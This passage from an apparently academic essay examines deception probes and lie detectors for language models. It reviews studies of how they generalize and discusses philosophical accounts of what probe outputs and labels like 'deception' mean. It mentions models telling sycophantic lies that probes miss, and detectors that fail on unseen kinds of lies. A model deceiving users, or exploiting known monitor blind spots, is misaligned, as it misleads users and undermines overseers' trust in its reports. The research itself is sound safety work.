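When the display label is "false", the dialogue probe makes slightly more errors than the sentence probe, because it flags more answers that are misleading but not false. When the label is "deceptive", it makes far fewer errors than the sentence probe, although nobody annotated its training sentences as deceptive. The dialogue probe may have learned something about deception, or it may have learned only to detect answers that don't fit their questions, such as the remark about predators.

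More varied training data can help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes the failures to narrow training data, not to any basic limit of probes. Probes trained on varied styles of text had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the others but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. A probe trained on every kind, including these lies, did well on all of them.

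Training on varied examples doesn't always help a classifier generalize. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, retrained whole language models, rather than small probes, to report whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, even when the researchers combined several kinds in training. The annotations were part of the difficulty, since about a quarter of them changed when a second AI system reviewed them with full information about each case.

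### What a set of examples can settle

One general reason to expect such failures is that any sample fits more than one concept, as Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. A set of examples is only part of a concept's extension, which is everything the concept applies to, so it can't settle the concept's meaning. This applies to sentences as well as images.

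Suppose researchers annotate 1,000 sentences as true or false and leave another 1,000 unannotated. There are 2^1000 ways to sort the second group into "true" and "false", and all are consistent with the annotations. Most are arbitrary, and training is unlikely to find them, but some correspond to natural properties. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community".

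Researchers can rule out some of these properties with further examples, as von Klinski and colleagues did for following instructions. To rule out "true and commonly believed", they need true sentences that most people reject. They also have to be sure the annotations are correct, and the facts have to be ones the language model could have learned. These requirements exclude disputed or vague sentences such as "France is hexagonal", and they make it hard to test a probe on the questions people most want to use it for.

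Räz adds that a method choosing from a fixed list of concepts can only return the best one on the list, which may not be the one the network uses. He recommends combining methods and using artificial data in which researchers annotate intermediate features as well as the final categories. This would give researchers more control over which concept they are testing for, but the data would still be a limited set of examples.

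### False, or true and misread?

Three examples are a film with a value of 0.97, a student who scowls in concentration while the screen shows "anger: 80%", and the correct answer "(13)" with the display label "deception". The four accounts differ on whether these outputs are false, and therefore on what their display labels should be. The table uses Shea's version of the teleosemantic view.

| Account | The film | The student | The answer "(13)" |
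|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | "85% of films with this score show pneumonia" (true) | "scowling" (true) | "ignores the instruction" (true) |
| Teleosemantic | "97% of films with this score show pneumonia" (false) | "most observers would say anger" (true) | "a false statement" (false) |
| Externalist | "97% of films with this score show pneumonia" (false) | "angry" (false) or "has an angry expression" (true) | "a false statement" (false) |
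| No content | the program's record on similar films | the observers' votes on similar faces | the probe's error rate on similar answers |

On the informational theories, each output represents whatever it correlates with most closely, so all three outputs are true and people misread them. On Shea's theory, an output's content depends on what training rewarded. The loss rewards values that match the proportion of films with each annotation, so 0.97 is inaccurate for a group in which 85% have pneumonia. One could object that training rewarded the network only for putting the higher value in the right position, and that the exact number has no content. In that case, the network would be right about 85% of the films and wrong about the rest.

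On Millikan's theory, what an output represents would depend on how people use it. If a teacher uses the face program to decide which students to calm, and calming them works only when they are angry, the output represents anger and is false of the student who is concentrating. If an advertising company uses the program to predict how viewers will describe an actor's face, the same output represents the viewers' likely descriptions and may be true.

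For Cappelen and Dever, the student's case depends on what the annotators intended to record. If the researchers asked "What does this person feel?", the annotations anchor the output to anger, even though the annotators could only guess. If they asked "Which word best describes this expression?", the output represents a facial expression, and the scowling student does have one that people call angry. The wording of the instructions can therefore determine whether the output is false, even though the annotators might have chosen the same words either way.

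The existing display label, "deception", is harder to defend in the case of "(13)". On Cappelen and Dever's account, the probe's output is false, because the annotators recorded whether sentences were true and "(13)" is a true answer. The annotators didn't record whether anyone was trying to deceive, so "deception" would go beyond the output's content even if the answer had been false. On all four accounts, a label for such a probe should describe the sentence or the probe's past performance, not the language model's intentions.

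Cappelen and Dever's principle about knowledge complicates the case of the film. Doctors can't come to know that 97% of such patients have pneumonia, because it isn't true, but they could come to know that 85% do. So the content that would give them the most knowledge seems to be "85%", as on the informational view, although the engineers meant the number as an ordinary probability. Suppose the engineers halve the scores so that the screen shows 85%. On the informational view, they have only changed the notation, like relabelling a thermometer in Fahrenheit, but if 0.97 meant 97%, they have replaced a false output with a true one.
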